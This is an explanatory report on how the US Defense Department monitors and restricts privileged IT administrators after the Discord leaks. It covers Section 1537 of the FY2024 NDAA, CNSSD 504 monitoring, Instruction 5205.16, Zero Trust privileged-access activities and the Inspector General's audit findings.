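Stricter access can also keep analysts from finding reports they need, because they often learn that a report matters to them only by coming across it. Someone who studies arms shipments to one country may need a report about a port in another, but if she can't see it on the network, she won't know to ask for it. Sherman raised this problem at a conference in May. He wanted analysts to be able to "connect those dots" across the large collections on Intelink, the intelligence agencies' internal web service, but said that the department also needed "some sort of data access controls", according to Breaking Defense's *Zero trust ‘sure as heck’ might have helped stop Discord leaks* (2023).

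The department promised in its fact sheet to guard against any "overcorrection" that might impede information sharing. A senior official told DefenseScoop that the aim was to validate people's need to know, "not necessarily turning off access".

This is a reasonable answer for analysts, but the dilemma hardly arises for IT staff, who do not need the intelligence to do their work. The department could have blocked maintenance accounts from opening the reports with little harm to analysis, while it argued about how far to restrict everyone else. Neither press reports of Sherman's memo nor published accounts of Austin's June directives describe a separate restriction for maintenance staff.

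### What came of the orders

Austin asked for quarterly updates on the work, The Washington Times reported. The department does not appear to have published any of them, or the results of Sherman's data call. It has some reason for secrecy, since a list of poorly monitored networks would help a spy, but it could have released totals without naming any systems, such as how many privileged accounts components removed or how many components certified on time.

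Most of the public evidence of action from those months is Singh's remarks about email lists, printing and staff training. As an example of the training, she mentioned a notice that appeared whenever she opened her computer, reminding her that she was in a classified space.

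## What do law and monitoring rules now require for privileged users?

In December 2023, Congress turned some of that year's orders into law. Section 1537 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024, the annual defense policy law, requires the department to enforce its rules on user activity monitoring (UAM) and least privilege. It also includes a rule specifically for administrator accounts, but that rule is narrower than it appears and probably would not have stopped Teixeira.

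### Section 1537, clause by clause

The act became law on 22 December 2023. Section 1537 appears as a note to the U.S. Code section titled *Defense Information Assurance Program*, and Congress does not appear to have amended it as of July 2026.

Under clause (a), the Secretary of Defense must require the head of every component to "fully implement" the existing rules on UAM and least privilege. This covers everyone in the component with access to classified information and networks, including contractors. Congress specifically named Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSD 504), which sets monitoring standards for the whole executive branch, and the department's own directive on insider threats. Both date from 2014, but the clause also covers any successors.

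The clause orders the department to follow its own rules, which suggests that Congress doubted whether components were doing so. McKeown had admitted in May 2023 that the department was not logging everything it should. The clause strengthens one rule by requiring components to follow least privilege. Austin had told them only that they "should" do so. But Congress neither defined least privilege nor set a deadline, so components still have a lot of room to decide which rights an administrator needs.

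The most relevant rules for administrators may not be public. By September 2016, CNSSD 504 had an annex on "Privileged User and Privileged Access Controls", according to the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), which helps agencies set up monitoring programs. The task force does not release that version of the directive to the public. Clause (a) covers any annex to the directive, so these controls bind the department.

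Clause (b), written for administrators, requires components to use automated controls to detect and block privileged accounts that perform "general user activities not requiring privileged access". An administrator typically also has an ordinary account for email and reading. If she opens an infected email attachment while using the privileged account, the malicious program runs with her administrator rights. Blocking email and web browsing on that account greatly reduces this risk. It also makes the account's logs easier to interpret, because they should contain little except maintenance.

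The clause does not cover misuse of the privileges themselves. When an administrator opens a colleague's private folder, that isn't a general user activity, because an ordinary user can't do it. The clause also wouldn't have kept Teixeira from searching JWICS with an ordinary account. However, clause (b) is broader than clause (a) in that it applies to a component's systems, devices and personnel generally, so it should also cover the administrators of unclassified networks.

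Clause (c) requires each component to test itself against insider threats at least once every two years, using "threat-realistic" methods. A tester might log on as a maintenance worker, collect reports on a subject unrelated to the job, and see how long it takes anyone to notice. This is a much better check than the 2023 self-assessments, because it tests the monitoring directly instead of relying on the component's own opinion of it. But Congress did not require the tests to include a rogue administrator, so a component that tests only ordinary accounts would seem to comply. The results go to the under secretary for intelligence and security, the CIO, and the director of operational test and evaluation. If the two years run from the date of the act, every component should have finished a first round by December 2025.

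Clause (d) sets the only fixed deadline. A report on how the department was implementing the section was due to the armed services and intelligence committees of both chambers on 19 June 2024, 180 days after enactment. Congress did not require a public version, and it is unclear whether the department has released one.

### How user activity monitoring works

CNSSD 504 defines UAM as the technical ability to record what a person does "at any time, on any device" that accesses government information. According to NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, every agency must be able to record keystrokes, capture images of the screen, collect the full content of applications such as email and chat, track a document even after someone renames or moves it ("file shadowing"), and attribute the data to a specific user.

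User activity monitoring (UAM) can capture much more than an ordinary audit log. A log might show that an account opened a certain file at 2:14 a.m. and then printed it. UAM can also show what the person typed into the search box beforehand and what else was on the screen.

A program on each workstation, called an agent, collects and reports the data. Nobody could watch all of it, so insider-threat staff write triggers, logical rules that produce an alert when the data match them. For example, a trigger might fire when someone in a maintenance job opens more than 20 intelligence reports in a week. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *NITTF Insider Threat Guide* (2024) treats UAM as something analysts do, not just software, because a person has to choose the triggers and interpret the alerts.

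In the Defense Department, those analysts work in hubs like the Air Force's. If an alert still looks worrying after they examine it, the hub passes it to commanders, security officials or investigators. Agencies must tell the FBI immediately about any sign that someone has disclosed classified information to a foreign power.

A trigger like the one above would probably have flagged Teixeira, but someone has to write it first, and someone else has to act on the alert.

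Monitoring also cannot detect photos taken with a phone or notes written by hand. In May 2025 federal agents arrested Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). He had allegedly tried to pass handwritten notes based on top secret material to someone he believed to be a foreign agent. An opinion article, Nextgov's *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), used the case to argue for updating the minimum requirements in CNSSD 504. An update may be worthwhile, but more recording would help only indirectly against copying by hand, by showing what was on the person's screen at the time.

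Responsibility for monitoring depends on who runs the network. An agency that administers a classified network for others must install user activity monitoring on it and share the results under a written agreement. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that agencies often wrongly assume that whoever provides the connection also does the monitoring. Some providers only carry the traffic and cannot see what happens on the computers at either end.

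This confusion could easily arise on JWICS, because it connects networks run by many organizations. Federal News Network reported after the leak that the DIA, which manages JWICS, inspects the connected networks and checks how well they monitor for insider threats. Doug Cossa, then the agency's CIO, said it had made "several dozen" inspections over the previous year and that insider-threat monitoring had become a higher priority.

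### Why an administrator's normal work looks suspicious

Monitoring works less well for administrators because their misuse often looks like their usual work. The task force's guide lists events that agencies should be able to trace to a user, and it classes some of them as signs of a violation. The table pairs five of these events with invented but ordinary explanations.

| Event | Innocent explanation | Possible misuse |
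|---|---|---|
| Privileged access after hours | Installing updates while few people are working | Copying files while nobody is around |
| Restarting or resetting a system | Finishing an update | Interrupting the monitoring software |
| Disabling the audit mechanism | Repairing a log that has filled a disk | Hiding whatever comes next |
| Downloading to a local device | Making a backup before a repair | Taking files out of the building |
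| Changing permissions on a file | Restoring a colleague's access | Opening a restricted folder |

If 300 administrators on a network each set off triggers like these five times a day, analysts would receive 1,500 alerts a day, nearly all harmless. They would probably make the triggers less sensitive or stop reading the alerts carefully, and either would make a real thief harder to catch.

The guide recommends using personnel records to put alerts in context, since a job title can explain behaviour that seems odd. This works well for most staff. If an accountant restarts a server, her job title makes the event more suspicious. But an administrator's job title makes almost everything in the table look normal, even when he is misusing his access. It would be more useful to know whether anyone had asked for the change, and the department's Zero Trust plan would address this by tying analytics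 to administrators' approvals.

User activity monitoring (UAM) should be better at catching an IT specialist who reads intelligence out of curiosity than one who abuses administrator rights. Fixing a printer wouldn't explain a long series of searches about Ukraine, but changing the permissions on a folder could easily be part of a repair.

It is also hard to keep administrators away from the monitoring. Installing UAM requires administrative rights on the network, so the people who install and maintain it are privileged users. Some smaller programs borrow IT staff for this work. The guide's solution is to put them under the strict management of the insider-threat program and forbid them to tell unauthorized people what the monitoring can do. The recordings need protection too, because anyone who can open them may be able to read colleagues' emails and the classified documents on their screens.

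The U.S. Navy's insider-threat office runs user activity monitoring (UAM) on the service's classified networks and manages a random polygraph program for privileged users. Polygraphs do not reliably detect lies, but the prospect of one might deter some people, and the test does not depend on logs that an administrator could alter.

### The instruction of December 2024

On 20 December 2024 the Defense Department replaced its 2014 directive with Instruction 5205.16, *The DoD Insider Threat Program*. Component heads must ensure that user activity monitoring covers their classified systems, as CNSSD 504 requires. Each component must also have an insider threat hub and assess its own compliance every year.

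The most important provision for administrators gives the component's insider-threat program "operational control" over the configuration and use of monitoring tools, in consultation with the component's CIO. Published accounts of Sherman's memo had mentioned no such rule. The safeguard is incomplete, because an administrator can still have the technical ability to switch off the monitoring software even if the insider-threat office chooses its settings. But if the agent on a workstation stops reporting, the hub has the authority and a good reason to find out why.

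Two other provisions could help with someone like Teixeira, whose supervision was split between Cape Cod and Maryland. Components must cover everyone assigned to them and promptly report concerns about a person to the hub of that person's parent organization. The chief of the National Guard Bureau must write procedures for Guard personnel. The department's CIO must also work with the Director of National Intelligence to make monitoring consistent between the department's systems and those under the director's rules, which include JWICS.

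But the instruction has no separate rules for privileged users. It does not mention least privilege, the ban on using privileged accounts for everyday tasks, or the realistic tests every two years. These omissions are surprising because the department approved the instruction almost exactly a year after Congress passed section 1537. The statute still applies, and other guidance may cover these points, but a manager who relied on the instruction alone could miss the parts of the law that matter most for administrators.

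The rules are also looser on unclassified networks. On 29 August 2023, four months after the arrest, the under secretary's office issued a memo about the department's main unclassified network, titled "Stand-down of the Non-Secure Internet Protocol Router User Activity Monitoring Program". The instruction incorporates and cancels that memo, and directs components to use "cyber monitoring capabilities" on unclassified systems according to their own priorities and risk assessments. An administrator on those systems may therefore face much lighter monitoring than one on SIPRNet or JWICS.

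The Air Force had already issued its own insider-threat instruction on 10 May 2024. One of its aims is to improve the technical means of monitoring and auditing users on the service's systems (Department of the Air Force, 2024). Like the Defense Department's instruction, it sets out what the service is supposed to do but does not show how many of its classified workstations have working user activity monitoring.

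### What happened to the joint office?

Austin wanted a joint office for UAM, to be called the Joint Management Office for Insider Threat and Cyber Capabilities. CNN (2023) reported that officials had 90 days to establish the office, but Federal News Network described the order as a request for a plan within that time. If only a plan was due, officials could have met the deadline without ever establishing the office.

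There is no clear public evidence that the office ever opened. The December 2024 instruction does not mention it, even though it assigns responsibilities to many other offices. The instruction does require the under secretary for intelligence and security and the CIO to coordinate on overseeing UAM and improve threat monitoring "across all DoD networks". Austin had described the joint office's job in almost the same words. The most likely explanation is that the department gave the work to these two officials and either dropped the office or never set it up.

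The available budget summaries also don't mention the joint office, but this is weak evidence because they cover research and development, and the salaries of a small coordinating office would normally come from a different account. HigherGov's *Countering Threats Automated Platform* describes a system that combines UAM data with personnel, security and law enforcement information. The department requested $5.0 million for it in fiscal 2026, down from about $6.1 million the year before, and the money goes through the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. HigherGov's *Insider Threat* tracks an older research line that received about $12.5 million in 2024 and nothing in 2025, and the department requested nothing for 2026.

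The department had tried something similar before. The 2024 instruction cancelled a March 2017 memo on establishing an "Insider Threat Enterprise Program Management Office". Officials evidently like the idea of coordinating monitoring centrally but have trouble making it permanent.

A joint office could have been especially useful for monitoring administrators. An administrator who maintains systems for several components may leave traces in several hubs, with too little in any one of them to raise concern. Noticing the pattern now depends on how well the hubs share data.

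### Contractors' classified systems

Many administrators of classified systems work for companies. Section 1537 covers contractors who are part of a component's personnel, such as a company technician who maintains a server on a base. Classified systems on a company's premises fall under a separate rule for industry, part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Section 117.18 of that rule requires contractors to protect their classified information systems through a risk-based security program that incorporates the minimum standards for insider-threat programs. They must also follow guidance from the government agency that oversees them, which for most defense contractors is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Much of the detail on managing administrator accounts therefore comes from that agency's guidance and the security controls it applies to each system.

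Instruction 5205.16 is more specific about monitoring and requires component heads to ensure that user activity monitoring (UAM) also covers classified systems authorized under the industrial security program. A contractor's administrator should therefore be subject to the same kinds of recording as a government administrator. The Department of Defense also told its under secretary for acquisition to write contract clauses imposing uniform insider-threat requirements on companies.

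The ban on everyday use of privileged accounts less clearly covers a company's own systems. Clause (b) of section 1537 applies to the "systems, devices, and personnel of the component", and a server that a contractor owns and runs might not count as one of the component's systems. The government could still impose the same restriction through a contract or as a condition of authorizing the system.

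In fiscal 2025 the agency conducted more than 4,600 security reviews of contractors, recorded 815 security violations and documented over 1,000 open vulnerabilities at cleared facilities, the Government Accountability Office told Congress (GAO, 2026). These totals cover industrial security in general, so they don't measure how well companies control their administrators. But they show that many contractors fall short of existing rules, so some classified systems at companies may lack the required monitoring.

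## How is Zero Trust meant to change an administrator's account?

The Defense Department's Zero Trust programme would change administrators' privileges, whereas monitoring only records how they use them. A Zero Trust network does not trust a person or computer just because they are already inside it, so an administrator would lose most of her permanent privileges and request temporary ones when she had a job to do.

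The programme was not a response to the leak. The Defense Department (DoD) set up an office to run it in January 2022, finished the strategy that October and released it on 22 November, as Baker (2022) reported in *Defense Department Releases Zero Trust Strategy*. The FBI arrested Teixeira almost five months later.

DoD's (2022) Zero Trust strategy was mainly aimed at foreign hackers, above all China's, who break through a network's outer defences and then "roam freely" inside it. The department wanted users to have access to "only the data they need and when needed", which is close to the need-to-know rule. This limit also suits insiders, because someone with a clearance and an account is already past the outer defences. The strategy named the department's main unclassified network and SIPRNet as examples of where the limit should apply, but did not list JWICS among them.

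### What the department requires

The department split the work into 152 numbered activities under seven headings, such as users, devices and data. DoD's *Zero Trust Execution Roadmap v1.1* (2024) places 91 of them in the target level, due by the end of fiscal 2027 (30 September 2027), and the other 61 in the advanced level. Resnick (2025), in slides from the programme's office, gave fiscal 2032 as the deadline for the advanced level.

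Every component must reach the target level, but the original roadmap (DoD, 2022) required the advanced level only of "certain organizations", depending on how sensitive their systems and information are. Some administrators may therefore never encounter a safeguard that appears only at the advanced level.

The current list of activities is in DoD's *Roadmap Updates*. These eight matter most for administrators:

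| Activity | Level | What changes for an administrator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 Inventory of users | Target | Her component lists her as a privileged user |
| 1.7.1 Deny by default | Target | She loses rights that her job does not require |
| 1.4.1 Privileged access management, part 1 | Target | Emergency and built-in accounts go into a PAM tool, where the software allows it |
| 1.4.2 Privileged access management, part 2 | Target | She does her other privileged work through the tool too |
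| 1.2.2 Rule-based dynamic access | Target | She gets rights for a limited time and task, where possible |
| 1.6.1 Behaviour analytics and UAM | Target | Software records what she does and learns what is usual for her |
| 1.4.3 Real-time approvals, part 1 | Advanced | The tool approves or denies her requests automatically |
| 1.4.4 Real-time approvals, part 2 | Advanced | The tool considers her past behaviour when it decides |

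The list sets out what components must achieve but gives little detail on how to do it. Much of the practical advice comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect the government's classified systems. In January 2026 it began publishing guidelines that sort the activities into five phases. It released Phase One, with 36 activities, and Phase Two, with 41, at the end of that month (NSA, 2026). The other 14 target-level activities are in an earlier Discovery phase.

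The guidelines NSA published in January stop at Phase Two. Phases Three and Four will cover the advanced level, according to NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026). The series therefore gives components detailed advice on the first six activities in the table, but not yet on the last two. NSA calls its recommendations "not prescriptive or mandatory" and expects components to adapt them.

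### Finding the accounts and cutting them back

A component must know which accounts exist before it can control its administrators' accounts. Activity 1.1.1 requires it to list its ordinary and privileged users and identify any applications that manage their own accounts.

Accounts are easiest to lose track of in those applications. A database might have a separate administrator login that does not appear in the network's main directory. When an administrator leaves, the component deletes her network account but may forget the one in the database, and a former colleague who knows the password can keep using it. NSA's *User Pillar*, the guideline that covers these activities, recommends checking the list against system logs, which should reveal accounts that people forgot to report.

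Activity 1.7.1 then requires components to review everyone's permissions, revoke any they do not need, and set applications to refuse access unless a person's role allows it. The activity also covers the accounts that software uses, such as a backup program's.

Activity 1.7.1 goes further than Sherman's 2023 order to remove unneeded privileged accounts, because it also applies to administrators who are still in the job. Components must remove or reduce these administrators' permanent privileges "where possible".

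### The vault

Administrators often share passwords. A server typically comes with a built-in account that has full control over it, and four people on a team may all know the password. If one of them uses the account to copy files, the log records the account but not which person used it.

Privileged access management (PAM) is meant to solve this problem. The component stores the passwords in a digital vault, where they can be used only through the PAM tool. An administrator signs in to the tool as herself, with a second proof of identity such as a smart card, and the tool checks whether she may use the account. It then connects her and records who she was, when she started and what she did. The component can also change the password after each use so that old passwords stop working.

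Components move privileged work into a tool in two stages. For activity 1.4.1, they install the tool, identify which applications and devices work with it, and use it to control emergency and built-in accounts on those that do. For activity 1.4.2, they connect the more difficult applications, until all privileged work goes through the tool and access is, in the department's words, "fully managed".

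In practice, coverage won't be quite complete, because some software cannot work with a privileged access management (PAM) tool. The department acknowledged in its 2024 roadmap that older systems may accept only a username and password, and may keep poor logs. The NSA recommends that components document each case, assess the risk, and approve or reject an exception. If they approve one, they should add safeguards, such as extra monitoring, and review the exception periodically. The department aims to replace or retire the software eventually.

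Exceptions are a reasonable way to handle old software, since switching off a system a military unit depends on could do more harm than leaving it outside the vault for a year. But components can judge the risk themselves, and the department's list sets no limit on the number of exceptions they may approve. The software with exceptions is also likely to be the oldest and worst protected, so a component that has moved 95% of its applications to the tool may still have left out the ones an attacker would choose.

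A vault also creates a new risk, because whoever runs the PAM tool could give themselves rights on any connected system and then delete the record. The NSA recommends separating the job of administering the tool from the job of monitoring and auditing it. Sherman's 2023 orders on logging seemed to lack such a rule.

The NSA recommends "separate credentials" for each task, but its wording would allow one person to hold both sets. The safeguard works only if a component gives the two jobs to different people, which is what separation of duties normally means. That may be difficult at a small base with three IT staff, although an auditor at headquarters could do the checking remotely.

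### Temporary rights

A vault controls who can use a privileged account, but someone with access might keep it all year. Activity 1.2.2 addresses this through just-in-time administration, which grants rights only for a limited period, and just-enough administration, which grants only the rights the task requires.

For example, an administrator who has to reset a colleague's password might get the right to reset passwords in that colleague's office for 30 minutes. That right would not let her install software or open files.

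The NSA advises components to work out the minimum permissions for each task, decide how long they should last, and create a process for approving requests. If a component's PAM tool cannot grant rights this way, the agency says to replace it. The department does not list a PAM tool as a formal prerequisite for activity 1.2.2, though its description of the activity relies on one. A component that bought a basic tool for activity 1.4.1 without planning for 1.2.2 might have to buy another within a couple of years.

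Activity 1.6.1 requires components to install user activity monitoring (UAM) and behaviour analytics, software that learns how each person or machine normally behaves and flags departures from it. The NSA's examples of departures include logging on from an unusual place and making too many access requests. The agency suggests staging suspicious behaviour to check that the software reacts.

At target level, the department requires components to connect the analytics software to their identity records, "enabling future usage in decision making", but the analytics do not have to affect what an administrator is allowed to do. At advanced level, components move requests for privileged access into the PAM tool, which can approve or deny them automatically (activity 1.4.3). They also feed the behaviour analytics and UAM data into those approvals (activity 1.4.4).

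### When do permanent rights have to end?

The department's list is confusing about which level requires temporary rights. Activity 1.2.2, at target level, is complete when "all possible applications" use just-in-time and just-enough permissions for administrators. The outcome of activity 1.4.3, at advanced level, is almost the same: access to applications through PAM tools follows just-in-time and just-enough methods. Components have to reach target level by 2027 and advanced level by 2032, so it is odd to require this at both.

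The most sensible interpretation is that rights must become temporary at target level, perhaps with a supervisor approving each request, and the approvals become automatic at advanced level. The title of activity 1.4.3, which refers to "real time approvals", supports this. The NSA's advice also supports it by recommending just-in-time access under activities 1.2.2 and 1.4.2, both at target level.

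The overlap may be partly a drafting problem, because the department revised only the target-level activities in its current list and left the advanced ones for the next revision. But activity 1.2.2 was already at target level in the 2022 roadmap, so the two activities have overlapped from the start.

The overlap matters because the department does not define "all possible". A component could decide that temporary rights are not yet possible for most of its software, claim to have completed activity 1.2.2, and leave that software for activity 1.4.3. If the component is not required to reach advanced level, it might never get to that software.

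It is also unclear how temporary the rights must be, because the NSA leaves the time limit to each component. A two-hour limit would be a real restriction. A 12-hour grant that an administrator renews every morning would still technically be just-in-time, but much closer to a permanent right.

### Patching a storage server

Suppose an administrator has to install a security patch on a server that stores intelligence reports. The job takes 40 minutes, once a month.

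With permanent (or "standing") rights, she logs on with her administrator account, installs the patch, restarts the server and checks that the files still open. Nobody has to approve the work, and she had the rights before it and keeps them afterwards. She needs them for less than one of the roughly 730 hours in a month. The rest of the time, she could still use them to copy the reports, and so could a hacker who had stolen her password.

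At the Zero Trust target level, an administrator who needs to update a server signs in to the privileged access management (PAM) tool with her smart card, requests rights on that server only, and enters the maintenance order number. Her team leader approves the request. For the next two hours, she can install updates and restart the server, but she cannot change who may open its folders. Her rights then expire. The tool records the session and sends the log to a security team she isn't part of. Another component might choose a different time limit or approver, but the department's Zero Trust activities call for something like this.

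A stolen password alone would now be nearly useless. The thief would also need the smart card and a believable reason for needing access, and the team leader might question a second patch to the server in the same week.

The arrangement protects the reports less well from the administrator herself. Just-enough rights work for resetting passwords, but a patch may replace parts of the operating system. The program that installs it therefore usually needs full control of the server. If she can choose what to install, she could install a program that copies the reports. To prevent this, the component could allow only software that someone else has already approved. The department has separate target-level activities for approving software and controlling which programs may run.

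Some kinds of encryption can also limit what an administrator can read. At target level, the department wants components to encrypt stored data, and it lists disk encryption as one acceptable method. Disk encryption protects the reports if someone steals the drive, but a running server unlocks its own disk, so an administrator who controls the server can probably read everything on it. If the component encrypts each report separately and keeps the keys elsewhere, the administrator can patch the server and move the files without being able to read them.

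At the advanced level, the privileged access management (PAM) tool can decide on the request without a team leader. It checks that the administrator belongs to the storage team, that the maintenance order exists and that the server is due for a patch. It then compares the request with her usual behaviour. She patches this server every month, at about this time, from the same workstation, so the tool approves the request within seconds. If the same request came from an unfamiliar laptop on a day with no maintenance scheduled, the tool could refuse it and alert the security team.

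In a hypothetical example from the NSA, a privileged access management (PAM) tool approves an administrator's request to maintain a database because it matches past patterns. The tool then denies a request from another administrator's account, made at an unusual hour from an unapproved device. A hacker turns out to control that second account.

Behaviour analytics should be best at catching a hacker using an administrator's account, because the hacker doesn't know the administrator's habits. An administrator who wants to steal the reports herself can wait for the monthly patch, make her usual request at the usual time, and copy what she can before her rights expire. Her request would look normal. Temporary rights would still make the theft harder, since copying a large archive in two recorded hours is more conspicuous than copying it slowly over a year.

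Automatic approval is not obviously safer than approval by a team leader. Software would apply its rules to every request, while a team leader who gets 30 requests a day may approve them all without reading them. But the team leader might know that the administrator has just resigned in anger, which is information the software probably wouldn't have.

Automatic refusals could also cause trouble in an emergency. If the server fails at 3 a.m. and the administrator has to fix it from a borrowed machine, her request will look suspicious even though it is legitimate. She would need an emergency account that bypasses the normal checks, which is presumably one reason the department wants those accounts in the vault first.

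### Would it have stopped the leak?

In May 2023, Breaking Defense ran a headline suggesting that Zero Trust might have helped stop the Discord leaks. Some parts of Zero Trust might have helped, but probably not the ones that apply to administrators' accounts.

If Teixeira's unit had finished all the PAM activities before he started work, the PAM tool would have given him administrator rights for a limited time, such as an hour, to repair a colleague's workstation. It would not have affected a search for "Ukraine" from his own desk, because he could run that search with his ordinary account, without administrator rights.

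In the Zero Trust plan, keeping a maintenance worker from reading intelligence with an ordinary account is mainly the job of the data controls.

Under these controls, known as attribute-based access control, the component tags its data with machine-readable labels that might record a report's classification, subject and intended readers. It then writes rules that compare the tags with facts about the person asking for access, such as their clearance, job and unit. A rule might let someone open a report on Ukraine only if they have a top secret clearance and an assignment that covers Ukraine. Such a rule would have blocked Teixeira, who had the clearance but not the assignment.

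DoD wants its data access controls to be able to, among other things, keep different groups' data apart even when it all has the same classification, which comes very close to enforcing need to know in software.

Components have to do only part of this work to reach target level, however. By 2027 they must agree on standards for tags, add basic tags by hand, and develop a policy on access to data. They must also monitor high-risk data and use the tags in data rights management, software that controls what people can do with a file. More detailed tags, automatic tagging and automatic enforcement of the access policy come at advanced level. The outcome that would have mattered most, detailed rules that protect "all data in all applications", also comes at that level.

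At one minute per report, tagging an archive of a million reports by hand would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one full-time employee. Some tags will be wrong, and a wrong tag could hide a report from an analyst who needs it. It makes sense that the department did not require all of this by 2027.

But a component could stop someone like Teixeira without most of this work. Maintenance staff need no intelligence on any subject, so an access rule would only have to identify which websites hold intelligence reports and which users are there to fix computers. A component could write that rule using the target-level activities alone. Activity 1.2.2 requires attribute-based access rules and temporary rights for administrators, and activity 1.7.1 requires applications to deny access by default. Neither specifically requires components to block maintenance staff from intelligence,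 so someone would have to decide to do it.

The behaviour analytics in activity 1.6.1 might have caught Teixeira, but this is less certain. Software that compares a person with his own past can miss someone who misbehaves from early on. Teixeira's known searches began only a few months after he started work at the base, so the software would have had little earlier activity to compare them with. Later searches about Ukraine might then have looked routine. Comparing him with other IT staff would probably have worked better, unless they were reading intelligence too. Some of them may have been, since his unit invited them all to weekly intelligence briefings.

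The data controls could also have made it harder for Teixeira to take documents home, because data rights management software can block printing. They could not have stopped him from reading a report he was allowed to open and typing up what he remembered, as he did at first. Only the rules on who may open a report could have prevented that.

Those rules would make administrators' accounts more important. In 2022 Teixeira apparently had no reason to misuse administrator rights, because his ordinary account was enough to see the reports. If the network had blocked him from the reports, he might have looked for a way around the block, and administrator rights can provide several. An administrator of the identity records could change his own listed job from maintenance to analysis, and a website administrator could turn off the rule. A component that introduces data controls should therefore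 put the accounts that control them into the vault first.

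## How far has Zero Trust got, and does it cover top secret networks?

In February 2025, 28 months after it finished its Zero Trust strategy, the Defense Department was 14% of the way to making its networks comply by the deadline of 30 September 2027. It does not appear to have published a newer percentage. The deadline applies only to unclassified and secret networks, but Teixeira found his reports on JWICS, a top secret network.

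### What the 14% means

Colonel Gary Kipe, chief of staff of the programme's office, gave the 14% figure at a conference and called it "a good start, but far from being done", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025). He said it covered areas where the department could stop hackers moving between parts of the network. Hackers often use stolen administrator passwords to do this, so some of the finished work may concern privileged accounts. But if the figure is a share of the 91 target-level activities, it equals about 13, and a component could have finished that many without installing a PAM tool. The department has not published a breakdown by component or a figure for privileged access.

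To meet the deadline, components had to work five to six times as fast as before. Some acceleration was to be expected, because the early years of such a programme are spent on inventories and plans, and many activities may finish together once the equipment works. But components still had a lot to buy. In September 2025 Randy Resnick, who headed the programme's office, said he had been telling them it was "time to buy" (Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz* (2025)). He expected them to need all 24 remaining months to receive the equipment, build the systems, write policies and move users and data across.

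### Signs of progress in 2026

The public evidence from 2026 consists of individual steps and officials' remarks. In February the department announced that an automated process would replace the paper form staff had used for decades to request access to systems (DoW CIO's *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026)). This could help when administrators change jobs, since software can compare an old approval with someone's current post more easily than a clerk can, but it does not by itself make anyone's rights temporary.

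In March Jeanette Duncan, chief information officer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said that "not everybody moved out at the same rate that we did". MeriTalk reported that she thought two changes over the previous year would help the rest meet the 2027 date. One made a separate defense organization responsible for network access without the department's smart cards.

The military services were still working towards target level. In May, an Army team presented an AI tool to speed up the transition (U.S. Army, *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Air Force had earlier listed unfinished policies, funding gaps and training among the problems it had to fix to succeed by fiscal 2027 (Department of the Air Force, *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*).

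Training matters especially for administrators, because they have to run the new controls as well as obey them. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides networks and shared IT services to much of the department. On 20 November he asked a conference audience whether anyone there had operated a Zero Trust network, and said that expecting a combatant command to run such a complex system properly without training "is a dream" (Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). An administrator who misconfigures an access rule could lock out the people who need a report or expose it to everyone.

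The 2027 deadline still stood that month. A reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform, then drew new attention to it (Bernstein 2026, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*). In November, Congress's auditor, GAO, published a Zero Trust review, *Cybersecurity* (2026), but it covers 22 civilian agencies and not the Defense Department.

### What the Inspector General checked

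The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (DODIG-2025-090, published on 29 April 2025) examined whether the department had complied with a December 2021 law. The law required a Zero Trust strategy, a set of principles, a technical architecture and a plan from each component. It also called for policies on least privilege, including for system and network administrators, more than a year before Teixeira's arrest.

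The auditors spent 2024 reading documents and interviewing officials, and found that the department had generally complied. On access, they cited a September 2024 instruction that requires system owners to follow least privilege. But the department had not finished policies for critical data, infrastructure, weapon systems and operational technology (computers that run physical equipment such as heating).

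They also read 11 of the 45 component plans. Seven contained everything the law required, and four did not:

- The National Guard Bureau submitted its plan 107 days late with none of the required elements. Officials had assumed that the Army's and Air Force's plans would cover its systems.
- The Defense Media Activity did not have a full picture of the IT it owned.
- The Defense Finance and Accounting Service was waiting to learn what DISA's shared Zero Trust package, Thunderdome, would offer.
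- The Defense Legal Services Agency was also waiting for information from DISA and had submitted no plan by late November 2024. It said it sent one that December.

The auditors chose these plans to represent different kinds of component, so four out of 11 is not a reliable estimate for all 45. The reasons are more informative than the count, because a component that doesn't know which servers it has cannot put their administrator accounts in a vault, and one that thinks somebody else is responsible may never try.

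The Guard's mistake is the most relevant to the leak, because Teixeira's wing belonged to the Air National Guard. The National Guard Bureau later confirmed that the Air Force's plan would include the Air National Guard's systems. The auditors still recommended that the Bureau work out which protections its own systems would inherit from the services, and they left that recommendation unresolved. Of their other six recommendations, they closed the one calling for a faster schedule for the missing policies. Officials had agreed to the remaining five but had not yet shown that they had finished the work.

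Thunderdome makes the deadline more realistic for small agencies, which can use a shared package instead of building their own. By January 2025 it covered 85 of the 91 target-level activities. It is unclear whether any of the other six concerned privileged accounts. Availability may also be a problem, since the Defense Media Activity said it had asked DISA for Thunderdome resources but did not get them.

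The audit is weak evidence about administrators' accounts because the auditors assessed policies and plans. They did not test whether anyone's rights expired after a repair, and a component could have had a perfect plan without changing anything on its network.

### A search for a new identity system

On 6 November 2026 DISA asked companies to propose a prototype for a new identity system, which records who each user is and which facts about them, such as their job, should decide what they can open. DISA called it the "critical first layer" of the Zero Trust architecture. In 2025 the department's CIO had made DISA responsible for providing such a system to the wider department, up to the secret level, by September 2027.

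Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, described the faults DISA finds in the current system. Its user directories are fragmented, and a tool that lets people work beyond their own service causes severe delays. Its older authorization models cannot evaluate facts about a user dynamically, and its workflows make it hard to separate roles.

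The last two faults matter most for administrators. A PAM tool might be set to grant rights only to current members of the storage team. If the identity system cannot supply that information at the time of the request, the tool has to get it elsewhere or rely on a fixed role that may be out of date. Poor separation of roles could let the same person request and approve access, which would make the approval worthless.

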